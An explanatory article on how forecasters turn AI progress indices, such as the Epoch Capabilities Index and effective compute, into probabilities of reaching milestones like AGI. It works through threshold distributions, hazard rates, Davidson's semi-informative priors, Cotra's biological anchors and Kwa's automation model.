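# Converting AI progress indices into probabilities of reaching capability milestones

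## How a progress index becomes a probability

A progress index is a number that rises as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. Forecasters use such indices to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, a capability defined in advance that AI either has or has not reached at a given date. Some indices measure the inputs to AI systems, such as effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Others measure performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

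Milestones differ widely in how much capability they require. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, uses the "Automated Coder", an AI model that automates machine learning engineering. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

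Neither definition includes an index value, and an index value is not itself a probability. The ECI scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To get from a reading of 160 to a statement such as "a one-in-seven chance within a year", a forecaster needs a transform, which is a function that turns an index value, or a change in it, into a probability. Two forecasters who agree on the index's past values and future growth can still disagree about when a milestone will be reached if they use different transforms.

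### Task success, threshold and arrival

Much confusion comes from treating three different probabilities as one. The most familiar is the chance that a model succeeds at a task. Researchers can measure this as a frequency by giving the model a hundred tasks and counting the successes. For each benchmark (a standard test for AI models), Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given ECI. Time horizons are based on similar curves. None of these curves shows when a milestone will be reached. A model that completes half of all day-long programming tasks cannot replace a programmer whose job requires 99% reliability. Even a model that completes 99% of them might not replace the programmer if the test leaves out parts of the job.

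Suppose AI will reach the milestone when the index reaches some threshold, T. Nobody knows T, so the forecaster assigns probabilities to its possible values and uses them to calculate the probability that T is at or below today's index. This probability is a degree of belief about a single fixed number, not a frequency over repeated trials. Davidson likewise describes the probabilities in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

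If the milestone clearly has not arrived, T must lie above today's value, so this second probability is zero. A figure such as 5% therefore either describes what the forecaster believed before checking or concerns a milestone whose arrival is hard to detect, such as an ability that a model has but no one has yet brought out.

Most readers of a forecast want a third quantity, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next year. It depends on beliefs about T, the fact that the milestone has not arrived yet, and how fast the index is moving. The same beliefs about T give a high chance when the index is climbing quickly and almost none when it is barely moving.

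### Threshold distributions and hazards

Two assumptions make the arithmetic simple: the index never falls, and the milestone arrives at the moment the index reaches T. The forecaster's beliefs then take the form of a threshold distribution,

F(x) = P(T ≤ x),

which is the probability, before checking whether the milestone has arrived, that the threshold is x or lower. F climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. Suppose the index stands at x₀, the milestone has not arrived, and the index will rise to x₁. The chance of arrival along the way is

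[F(x₁) − F(x₀)] / [1 − F(x₀)].

The numerator is the probability assigned to thresholds between x₀ and x₁. Dividing by the denominator excludes thresholds that the index has already passed without the milestone being reached, and rescales the remaining probability to total 1.

Shrinking the gap between x₀ and x₁ leads to the hazard rate, which is the chance of an event per unit of time, or per unit of index, given that the event has not yet happened. Write f(x) for the slope of F at x, that is, the amount of belief per index point in that neighbourhood. The hazard per index point is f(x)/(1 − F(x)), and multiplying by the speed of the index, dx/dt, gives

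hazard per year = f(x)/(1 − F(x)) × dx/dt.

The units confirm it: chance per point, times points per year, is chance per year.

A hazard is a rate, and it can exceed 1. To get a probability for a whole period, one adds up the hazard over that period to get a total, H, and calculates 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the later months count only if the event has not already happened. For longer forecasts, one can also multiply together each year's chance of no arrival and subtract the product from one, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's method, explains.

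Statisticians developed this kind of model for machines and patients long before anyone applied it to AI. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models in which an event happens when a process first reaches a boundary, as when a component fails because its strength has fallen to a critical level. In several of its examples, the boundary is fixed and the process varies randomly. A threshold distribution for AI instead treats the boundary as uncertain and takes the path of the index as given. A forecaster who is also unsure of the path can repeat the calculation for many paths and average the results.

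Lee and Whitmore's review also distinguishes calendar time from what they call running time, a measure of accumulated wear such as a car's mileage. A progress index corresponds to mileage here. The term f(x)/(1 − F(x)) is a hazard in running time, and multiplying it by dx/dt converts it to a hazard in calendar time. Lee and Whitmore note that with a well-chosen running time, a component would weaken steadily, with little random variation. By the same reasoning, an index that captured everything relevant to a milestone would justify a narrow threshold distribution. A wide distribution reflects doubt about both the index and the milestone.

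### The logistic and normal curves

Nothing so far fixes the shape of F. Forecasters often take it from a small stock of link functions, S-shaped curves that map an unbounded index to a value between 0 and 1. (Statisticians usually give the name to the inverse function, which stretches a bounded quantity over the whole number line.) The logistic curve is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)).

Here m is the median, the index value at which F reaches 50%, and s is the scale, which sets how gradually F rises. Each rise of s points in the index multiplies the odds, F/(1 − F), by e, or about 2.7. The hazard, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), equals F(x)/s. It starts near zero, grows as the index approaches the median and levels off at 1/s per point.

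The normal curve is the running total of the bell curve, written F(x) = Φ((x − m)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation. It suits a threshold that is the sum of many small independent unknowns. A fair comparison of the normal and logistic curves gives both the same standard deviation, which for a logistic curve with scale s is about 1.81 × s. The two then look almost alike through the middle but differ in the tails. The normal curve's hazard also keeps rising, without levelling off, for as long as the milestone has not been reached.

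Both curves are also used to measure task success, which is one reason people confuse the probabilities. Epoch AI's benchmark curves are logistic too, but their height is an expected test score. Their steepness describes how quickly scores on a particular test rise with capability, and is no basis for choosing s in a threshold distribution.

### An invented example

For example, an index might stand at 160 and rise 15 points a year. A forecaster models the threshold for a milestone as a logistic distribution with a median of 190 and a scale of 10. F, the probability that the threshold is at or below the index's value, is 4.7% today and will be 18.2% in a year, when the index reaches 175. Because the milestone has not yet been reached, the forecaster can rule out thresholds at or below 160. The chance of reaching it within the year is therefore (18.2 − 4.7)/(100 − 4.7), or about 14%.

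The hazard formula gives the same answer in more steps. At 160, the hazard is 0.0047 per point, or 0.07 per year when the index rises 15 points a year. By the end of the year, it has risen to 0.27 per year. The total over the twelve months is 0.153, and 1 − e^(−0.153) is 14%. A forecaster who used the opening hazard of 7% as the forecast for the whole year would get about half the correct probability.

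A normal curve with the same median and standard deviation (18.1 points) gives about 16%. The table shows both curves over three years.

| Year | Index at start and end | Chance of arrival in the year, if none before: logistic | Same, normal | Chance of arrival by end of year: logistic | Same, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 to 175 | 14% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| 2 | 175 to 190 | 39% | 37% | 48% | 47% |
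| 3 | 190 to 205 | 64% | 59% | 81% | 79% |

In this range, the choice between the two curves matters less than their parameters. Moving the median from 190 to 200 cuts the first-year chance on the logistic curve from 14% to 6%. Keeping the median at 190 and halving the scale to 5 cuts it to between 4% and 5%, because a forecaster who is more confident that the threshold is near 190 must also be more confident that it isn't just above 160. If the index rises 15 points a year, forecasters who disagree by 30 points about the median disagree by about two years about the date.

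### When the index slows or stops

Suppose the index stops at 160. Then dx/dt in the hazard formula is zero, so the hazard and the chance of arrival are zero for as long as the index stays there. This follows from the assumptions that the milestone arrives when the index reaches the threshold and that the threshold is somewhere above 160.

Another forecaster might have reached the same 14% by assuming a fixed hazard of 0.153 per year, reasoning that people are working on the problem and each year brings some chance of success. After the index stops, this forecaster still gives a 14% chance for the next year, and 53% over a five-year standstill. The first forecaster gives 0% for the same five years.

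Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which might produce AGI, and considers several definitions of a trial. One is a calendar year, which gives a hazard per unit of time. Another is a 1% rise in the record for compute used to develop a single AI system, which gives a hazard per unit of progress. If that record stopped growing, there would be no more trials under the compute definition, but there would still be one a year under the calendar definition.

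Assigning zero probability to a milestone while the index is flat can be wrong, because progress can continue in ways the index does not measure. Engineers may build better tools around existing models, or a researcher may have an idea that needs no more compute than is already available. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random moments, so an advance remains possible at any instant while the index is flat. A fixed yearly hazard can also be wrong, because it gives the same forecast whether laboratories are doubling their compute every few months or have switched off their machines.

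A model can also include both kinds of hazard. Gan does this for a different event, a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use and accrues per month, while "step hazard" comes from training a stronger model and accrues per unit of capability gained. During a pause, the step hazard stops, and the state hazard continues but shrinks as safety research adds knowledge. Lee and Whitmore give the simpler example of a car, whose ageing depends on its years as well as its mileage. If half of the first-year hazard in the invented example came from calendar time and half from the index, stopping the index would leave a chance of about 7% a year of reaching the milestone. Gan's baseline also splits the catastrophe hazard equally, but this is an assumption, and no measurement supports an equal split for milestones either.

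Forecasters more often have to deal with a slowdown than a full stop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, which rules out AI research accelerating itself through software alone. Under this assumption, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. The paper then applies OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moves a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

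Their milestones are themselves index values, so the threshold is known and F jumps from 0 to 1 at that value. For a milestone such as the Automated Coder, their result supplies only dx/dt, and the forecaster still has to supply F. A change in the index's speed can cause a proportionally larger change in the yearly chances. If the index in the invented example rose 7.5 points a year instead of 15, the first-year chance would fall from 14% to 5%, because the index would spend the whole year in the region where the hazard per point is lowest. If the index stopped growing at 185, the milestone would have a 35% chance of ever arriving, whereas a constant hazard per year would make arrival certain in the long run.

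Forecasters sometimes use both kinds of reasoning without separating them. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that training compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade, and that after 2030 "the yearly probability of AGI craters". That is a hazard per unit of progress, and the yearly probability stays above zero because Patel expects some further gains from algorithms. In the same essay, he gave even odds of AI that learns on the job as well as a human by 2032, reasoning that seven years is a long time and that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. This sounds like a chance per year, but compute also grew enormously over those seven years, so the comparison fits either reading.

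The history of the field as a whole has the same limitation. While an index climbs steadily, any hazard per point can be rewritten as a hazard per year that gives the same forecast for every date, so a record of steady growth cannot show which is right. Davidson notes that if the number of AI researchers grows at a constant exponential rate, trials defined by percentage growth in research effort arrive at a constant number per year, just as calendar years do. Whitfill and colleagues start from the premise that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Only a change in the index's growth rate can show which hazard is right, and the two forecasts will already have diverged by then.

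## Counting failed trials: Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The forecaster imagines going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most accounts treat as the start of AI research. Each year the forecaster learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, so the forecast can't use benchmark results. The index is therefore the amount of effort already spent without success, which the transform treats as a count of failures and converts into a probability.

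### From Laplace's rule to a beta prior

Each of the model's trials has the same chance, p, of producing AGI, and nobody knows p. Laplace posed the same problem when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. Under his rule, after n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If a trial is a calendar year, there were 64 failures between 1956 and 2020. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

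Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Because the rule's initial estimate is so high, its estimate after 64 failures is still too high.

He keeps the trials and replaces Laplace's uniform distribution with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the values between 0 and 1. Two numbers fix its shape. One can think of them as successes (α) and failures (β) imagined before the real trials begin, and Davidson calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. Together they give the first-trial probability,

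p₀ = α/(α + β),

which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule has α = β = 1. Each real failure adds one to β, so after n failures the chance for the next trial is

α/(α + β + n) = 1/(1/p₀ + n/α).

With one virtual success, this is 1/(1/p₀ + n). Each failure lowers the chance because it is evidence that p is low, even though p never changes.

The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimated chance of success falls as trials fail. Suppose p₀ is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial drops to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction because 50 failures are not very surprising when each trial has a 1/100 chance of success. With ten, it drops only to 1/105. Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1.

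### The calendar-year version

Davidson's central value for p₀ is 1/300 per calendar year. (Epoch AI's guide to the method gives 4% as the best guess for this input, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 16/379 chance of AGI by 2036, or 4.2%, which is the figure in Davidson's table.

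A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 8.9% instead, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. The failures matter less when p₀ is lower. At 1/1000, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1064. Davidson concludes that decades of failure are weak grounds for a very low forecast. Someone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must already have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures do rule out very high forecasts, because the calendar-year version with one virtual success cannot give much more than Laplace's 20%, however large p₀ is.

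This model also has a threshold distribution, where the threshold is the number of trials needed. With one virtual success, the probability of AGI within the first n trials is

F(n) = n/(n + β).

This is a beta-geometric distribution. It is equivalent to applying the logistic link function to the logarithm of effort, with a median of ln β and a scale of 1, because n/(n + β) equals 1/(1 + e^(−(ln n − ln β))). For p₀ = 1/300, β is 299, so under the model there is a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, a 50% chance within 299 years, and a 20% chance that it takes more than 1,200.

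For a logistic curve on the index itself, the hazard per point rises as the index approaches the median. When the curve is on the logarithm instead, the hazard per trial falls from the first trial onward. A falling hazard makes sense for someone who has seen only failures, but much less sense for someone who can see a capability score approaching the level that the milestone requires.

### Choosing the first-trial probability and the start date

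To choose p₀, Davidson looks at four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Basis for the estimate | First-trial probability | Judged relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Highest |
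| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high value would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weak |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two such events in history | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

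The best data are on mathematical conjectures, which resemble AGI least. The 11 technologies resemble it more, but they are all successes, so Davidson tries to correct for the missing failures with his cautious estimate. He combines the four classes by judgement into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He describes all the arguments as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

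The start date, after which failures count as evidence, comes from the history of the field rather than from these classes. Davidson mainly uses 1956. His late alternative is 2000, because around then a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain. Moving the start to 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8% if p₀ is 1/300, but from 8.9% to 12% if p₀ is 1/100.

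### Counting researchers or compute

If a trial is a calendar year, each year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even to within an order of magnitude how much effort AGI requires. If each additional researcher-year counted as a trial, the model would put nearly all its probability within one or two orders of magnitude.

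To convert p₀, he assumes that the calendar-year forecast is right for a research field growing at a typical rate. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by peer-reviewed papers, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years without AGI count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years ahead count as about 40 more trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The forecast only doubles, although growth is two and a half times as fast, because the faster growth also raises the number of past failures.

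Each of Davidson's compute trials is a 1% rise in the record amount of compute used for a single system. To use these trials, he has to convert between compute and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, which makes a tenfold increase in compute equivalent to about 11 typical calendar years.

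The compute record rose by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between a dollar's worth in 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020, which counts as about 193 failed trials. Davidson expects the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 7% if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million, and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

| Trial definition | Low p₀ | Central p₀ | High p₀ | High p₀, start in 2000 |
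|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Switching from researcher-years to compute explains less of the rise from 8% to 15% than the table suggests. With central inputs, the exchange-rate method gives about 10%. The rest of the rise comes from averaging in estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution. Some of these cover only the period after training runs reach a brain-related level of compute, so they include few past failures.

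### How the report reaches 8%

Davidson gives each definition a weight of 30%, as of 1956, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updates these weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. The chance of AGI by then was 18% under the calendar-year definition and about 35% under the researcher-year definition, so its absence counts more heavily against the second. If these were the only two definitions and started with equal weights, their weights in 2020 would be 56% and 44%. The full mixture gives a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036 in the report's detailed table, or about 8% in its summary, and a 20% chance by 2100.

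Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 ranges from 1% to 18%. The low figure combines a p₀ of 1/1000 with half a virtual success, no compute trials and a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The high figure combines a p₀ of 1/100 with $100 billion of spending, mostly researcher and compute trials, and an 80% weight on a late start. Davidson calls both quite extreme because each combines several choices that shift the estimate in the same direction. He set the weights by intuition, so the range shows how much the estimate varies across inputs he finds plausible and has no measured error rate.

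### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the first-trial probability. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide wrote that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, has no sensible probability and should not determine the chances of all later trials. Davidson argues that the trials are dispensable. A forecaster can start with a distribution over the total effort AGI requires, and a p₀ of 1/300 then just expresses a belief such as "25% within a century". This gives p₀ a clear meaning, but the forecaster still has to justify the 25%.

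The reference classes have to supply that reason. Reviewers of the report suggested other classes: ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, hard business problems, and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson is unsure what values these would give. A commenter on his forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or greatly extended lifespans. The report's second reference class addresses this worry by capping p₀ so that the method does not predict too many breakthroughs, although Davidson puts little trust in the exact cap. He also proposed checking the method against technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but did not do so.

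A sceptic could argue for a much earlier start date, since people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year from 5000 BC as a full trial cuts the central calendar-year forecast to 0.2%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced slowly then. When he weights years by technological progress, the period before 1956 contributes only about 139 trials, and the forecast is 3.1%. His claim that the start date matters little holds for calendar years with a low p₀, but not for his high researcher-year estimate, which rises from 15% to 25% with a start in 2000.

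Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that timelines should be shorter because the number of people interested in AI timing keeps growing, so most of them will live shortly before AGI arrives. But people could have made the same argument at every earlier stage of that growth, when AGI was not close.

The most serious objection is that the model ignores how capable AI systems are. Davidson agrees that this makes its near-term forecasts too high, and offers a crude correction. A forecaster who judged in 2020 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 can count those five years as failures, which lowers the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He presents the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and says the method is of little use where people can measure what fraction of the way to the goal they have come.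 His later takeoff model, covered in the next section, starts from compute requirements instead.

Knowing how much work remains can change the forecast far more than that correction does. Davidson also models AGI as several independent tasks, all of which researchers must complete. If the forecaster knows only that at least one is unfinished, and holds the chance of AGI within 100 years fixed, the central calendar-year forecast rises from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. He takes this as evidence that a different curve would change his results by less than a factor of two. But if the forecaster knows that three independent tasks remain after 64 years of failure at each, even Laplace's rule, which tends to give high probabilities, gives 0.8% by 2036, compared with 20% for a single task.

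The form also works poorly with a known upper limit. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of compute) and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. With one virtual success and each tenfold increase as a trial, the beta-geometric curve puts more than half the probability below 10²³, because its tail is so long that it can fit 90% under the limit only by concentrating probability at the low end. Davidson recommends a different distribution in such cases.

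### If compute grows faster than forecast

The report's compute forecasts date from 2020. They project that the compute used in the largest training run will grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 with $100 million of spending, or by 4.3 with the $1 billion assumed in the central estimate. If it has instead grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, it rose by 3.6 orders of magnitude in the first six years. Patel argued that this pace cannot continue beyond this decade.

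At Davidson's exchange rate, those six years contain about 39 failed trials, which lower the chance per trial from 1/493 to 1/532. New trials also arrive faster, which outweighs this small reduction. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, the exchange-rate version with p₀ at 1/300 gives an 11% chance of AGI if fourfold growth continues, 6% if compute only doubles each year, and zero if the record stops rising. The calendar-year version gives 2.6% in all three cases.

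Fast growth also changes the weights in the mixture. One of the brain-based estimates gave even odds of AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 used. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year, it would have passed that level within a year, so this estimate should lose weight to those that put AGI at higher levels of compute. In the versions that combine compute trials with a beta prior, a larger training run that does not produce AGI lowers the next trial's chance of success by the same amount whether the resulting model can barely write a paragraph or can do most of a programmer's job.

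## Compute as the index: biological anchors and its successors

Unlike Davidson's beta prior for AGI, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from an estimate of how much compute its milestone needs. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, chose transformative AI (TAI) as her milestone. She defined it as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The threshold, T, is the number of FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra puts a threshold distribution on the logarithm of T, then estimates how much compute an AI project could afford in each later year.

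### Six anchors for one threshold

Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and considers six ways to estimate that amount. Two of them count computation directly. The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra sets the median a thousand times higher, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. It multiplies about 10²¹ animals alive at a time by 10⁴ FLOP per second each, the rate for a nematode worm, and by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

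The other four anchors use a formula:

training compute = c × h × K × P^α.

Here c is the compute a model uses per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra centres c on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed, with α around 0.8. The horizon length, h, is how many subjective seconds of experience each data point takes. It is short for a model that learns by predicting the next word, because feedback comes almost at once, but it might be years for a model that learns from the results of long projects.

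| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network using about ten times a brain's compute, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
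| Medium horizon | Same network as short horizon, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide curve over the logarithm of compute. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's computation by a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher requirements. The evolution anchor has a similar curve with its long tail towards lower ones. The three horizon curves get their width from uncertainty about every term in the formula. Within each range of horizon lengths, Cotra gives every order of magnitude the same probability. The genome curve is narrower because biologists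 know the size of the genome fairly exactly. The full threshold distribution is the weighted sum

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w₆F₆(x),

where x is the logarithm of compute. It can't rise above 90%, because Cotra assumes there will be no TAI this century if the requirement exceeds all six anchors.

Her weights come from judgements about F itself. She first gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, then 80% for the long-horizon anchor's compute or less, and divided that 80% among five anchors. She based the division partly on evidence. For example, she calculated that if the genome anchor were right, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but nobody had one.

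She had less evidence for horizon length, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty. One simple rule devotes a fixed share of the training data to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

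Cotra also adjusts the curves for the fact that TAI had not arrived by 2020. She sets the probability to about zero below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and the reduction shrinks as compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP. She argues that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least a hugely profitable one. This is a softened form of the division by 1 − F(x₀) in the conditional formula. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she lowered their weights accordingly.

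### Reading off the probability for 2050

Cotra estimates the chance of TAI by a given year by comparing the compute required to train it with the compute the largest training run could use. Her inputs start in 2025, with $1 billion spent on the largest run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the price of compute then halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The guide also says that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

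By 2050, the price of compute has halved ten times, so a dollar buys 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its cap of about $500 billion, assuming US GDP grows 3% a year, so the largest training run can use about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms have halved the requirement every three years since 2025, they have cut it about 320-fold. The run's effective compute, meaning the amount it would take to match it with 2020 algorithms, is therefore about 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra lowers the requirement to account for better algorithms, while later models raise the index, but with a single rate of algorithmic progress both methods give the same comparison between compute and requirement.

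The last step is to evaluate F at 7 × 10³⁴. If each anchor is approximated by a normal curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the lifetime anchor contributes 5 percentage points, short horizon 18, genome 7, medium horizon 16, long horizon 2 and evolution almost nothing. The total is 48%. Cotra's full calculation gives about 47% by 2050, 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. Changing the standard deviation to two or four orders of magnitude hardly affects the approximate 2050 figure, which stays between 47% and 50%.

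These are the chances of arrival by a given date. The conditional formula gives the chance for a particular year. During 2051, effective compute rises by about 0.23 orders of magnitude and F by 1.8 percentage points. If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2050, the chance that it arrives in 2051 is 1.8/(100 − 48), or about 3.5%. In the 2030s, before spending reaches its cap, effective compute rises faster, by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year.

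The full calculation has a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overestimated the probability of TAI in the near term, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it after the compute was affordable. She thought the model underestimated the probability for later decades, because researchers would probably find routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

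### From one threshold to a share of tasks

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development before the threshold. Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's later GATE model drop this assumption. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a newer forecasting model, outlines how both earlier models work. Both use Cotra's method to estimate the effective compute needed for AGI. They also divide the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As effective compute rises, AI automates more tasks, which adds to the research effort, improves the software and raises effective compute further. GATE also includes feedback through the wider economy.

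The share of tasks that AI can automate isn't the probability that it can automate all of them. If AI can do only half the tasks in AI research today, the probability that it can do all of them today is zero. A single run of a model that projects this share gives one date on which it reaches 100%. To get probabilities, a forecaster has to draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the model many times and calculate the fraction of runs in which AI reaches the milestone by a given year.

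The conversion is easiest to follow in a model by Thomas Kwa, set out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In Kwa's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, E:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln E₅₀))).

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how fast the share rises. This is the logistic link function with a median of ln E₅₀ and a scale of 1/v, but its height is a share of work. It reaches 99% when

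ln E = ln E₅₀ + 4.6/v,

because the natural logarithm of 99/1 is 4.6. The right-hand side is the threshold for the milestone "99% of AI research automated". A forecaster who knew E₅₀ and v exactly would know the threshold exactly. Uncertainty about the two numbers turns it into a threshold distribution.

Kwa assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. For AI to automate 99% of the tasks, effective compute has to grow from its January 2026 level by about 1,000-fold with the fastest combination of these values, about two-million-fold with the midpoints, and 24-billion-fold with the slowest combination. In his model, compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace held, reaching 99% would take 2.7 years in the fastest case, 5.7 years with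 the midpoints, and 9.3 years in the slowest case.

The pace doesn't hold in the model, because automation affects it. Software efficiency, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where L is human labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would with no automation. The automation curve therefore affects both the distance to the milestone and the speed of the index. In Cotra's calculation, a mistake about F leaves the speed unchanged.

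Kwa draws the inputs from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines to zero on either side. He gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The date is most sensitive to v and β, and the other inputs have modest effects.

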